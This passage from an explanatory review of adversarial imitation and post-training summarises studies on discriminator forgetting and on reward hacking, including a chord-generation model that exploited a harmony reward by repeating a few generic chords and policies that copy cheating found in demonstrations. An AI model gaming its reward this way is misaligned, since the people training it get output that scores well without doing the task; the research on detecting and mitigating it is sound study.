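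A third weakness is forgetting, which is why RARO's critic needed a store of past answers. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar remedy in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. They replaced half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training, while the student still learned only from its newest answers. They used the same teacher data as Ye and colleagues, with students of 7 and 8 billion parameters. With only new comparisons, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance six times during training, meaning it scored most of the student's answers above the teacher's. With old comparisons included, this happened once. The students' win rates rose by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

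Even a perfect discriminator would not penalise a policy for copying faults in the demonstrations, such as the cheating in those used to test VARL. Reward hacking can therefore still occur in adversarial imitation, although regularly refitting the discriminator makes some forms of it much harder.

That partial protection can be useful alongside another reward. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody. A learned reward for harmony led the model to repeat a few simple chords that fitted almost anything. A penalty for moving away from a reference model was not enough to prevent this.

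Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that compared the model's chord sequences with those in a collection of real music. Repetitive sequences scored well for harmony but were easy to tell from real ones, so their total reward fell. The discriminator received only the chords, so it could not detect when realistic chords clashed with the melody, but the harmony reward penalised those clashes.

The researchers updated the discriminator only when it had misclassified the model's recent outputs often enough, to keep it from improving much faster than the model. In simulations and in sessions with 12 expert musicians, the resulting model played more varied chords that also fitted the melody better, and the musicians felt more in control.
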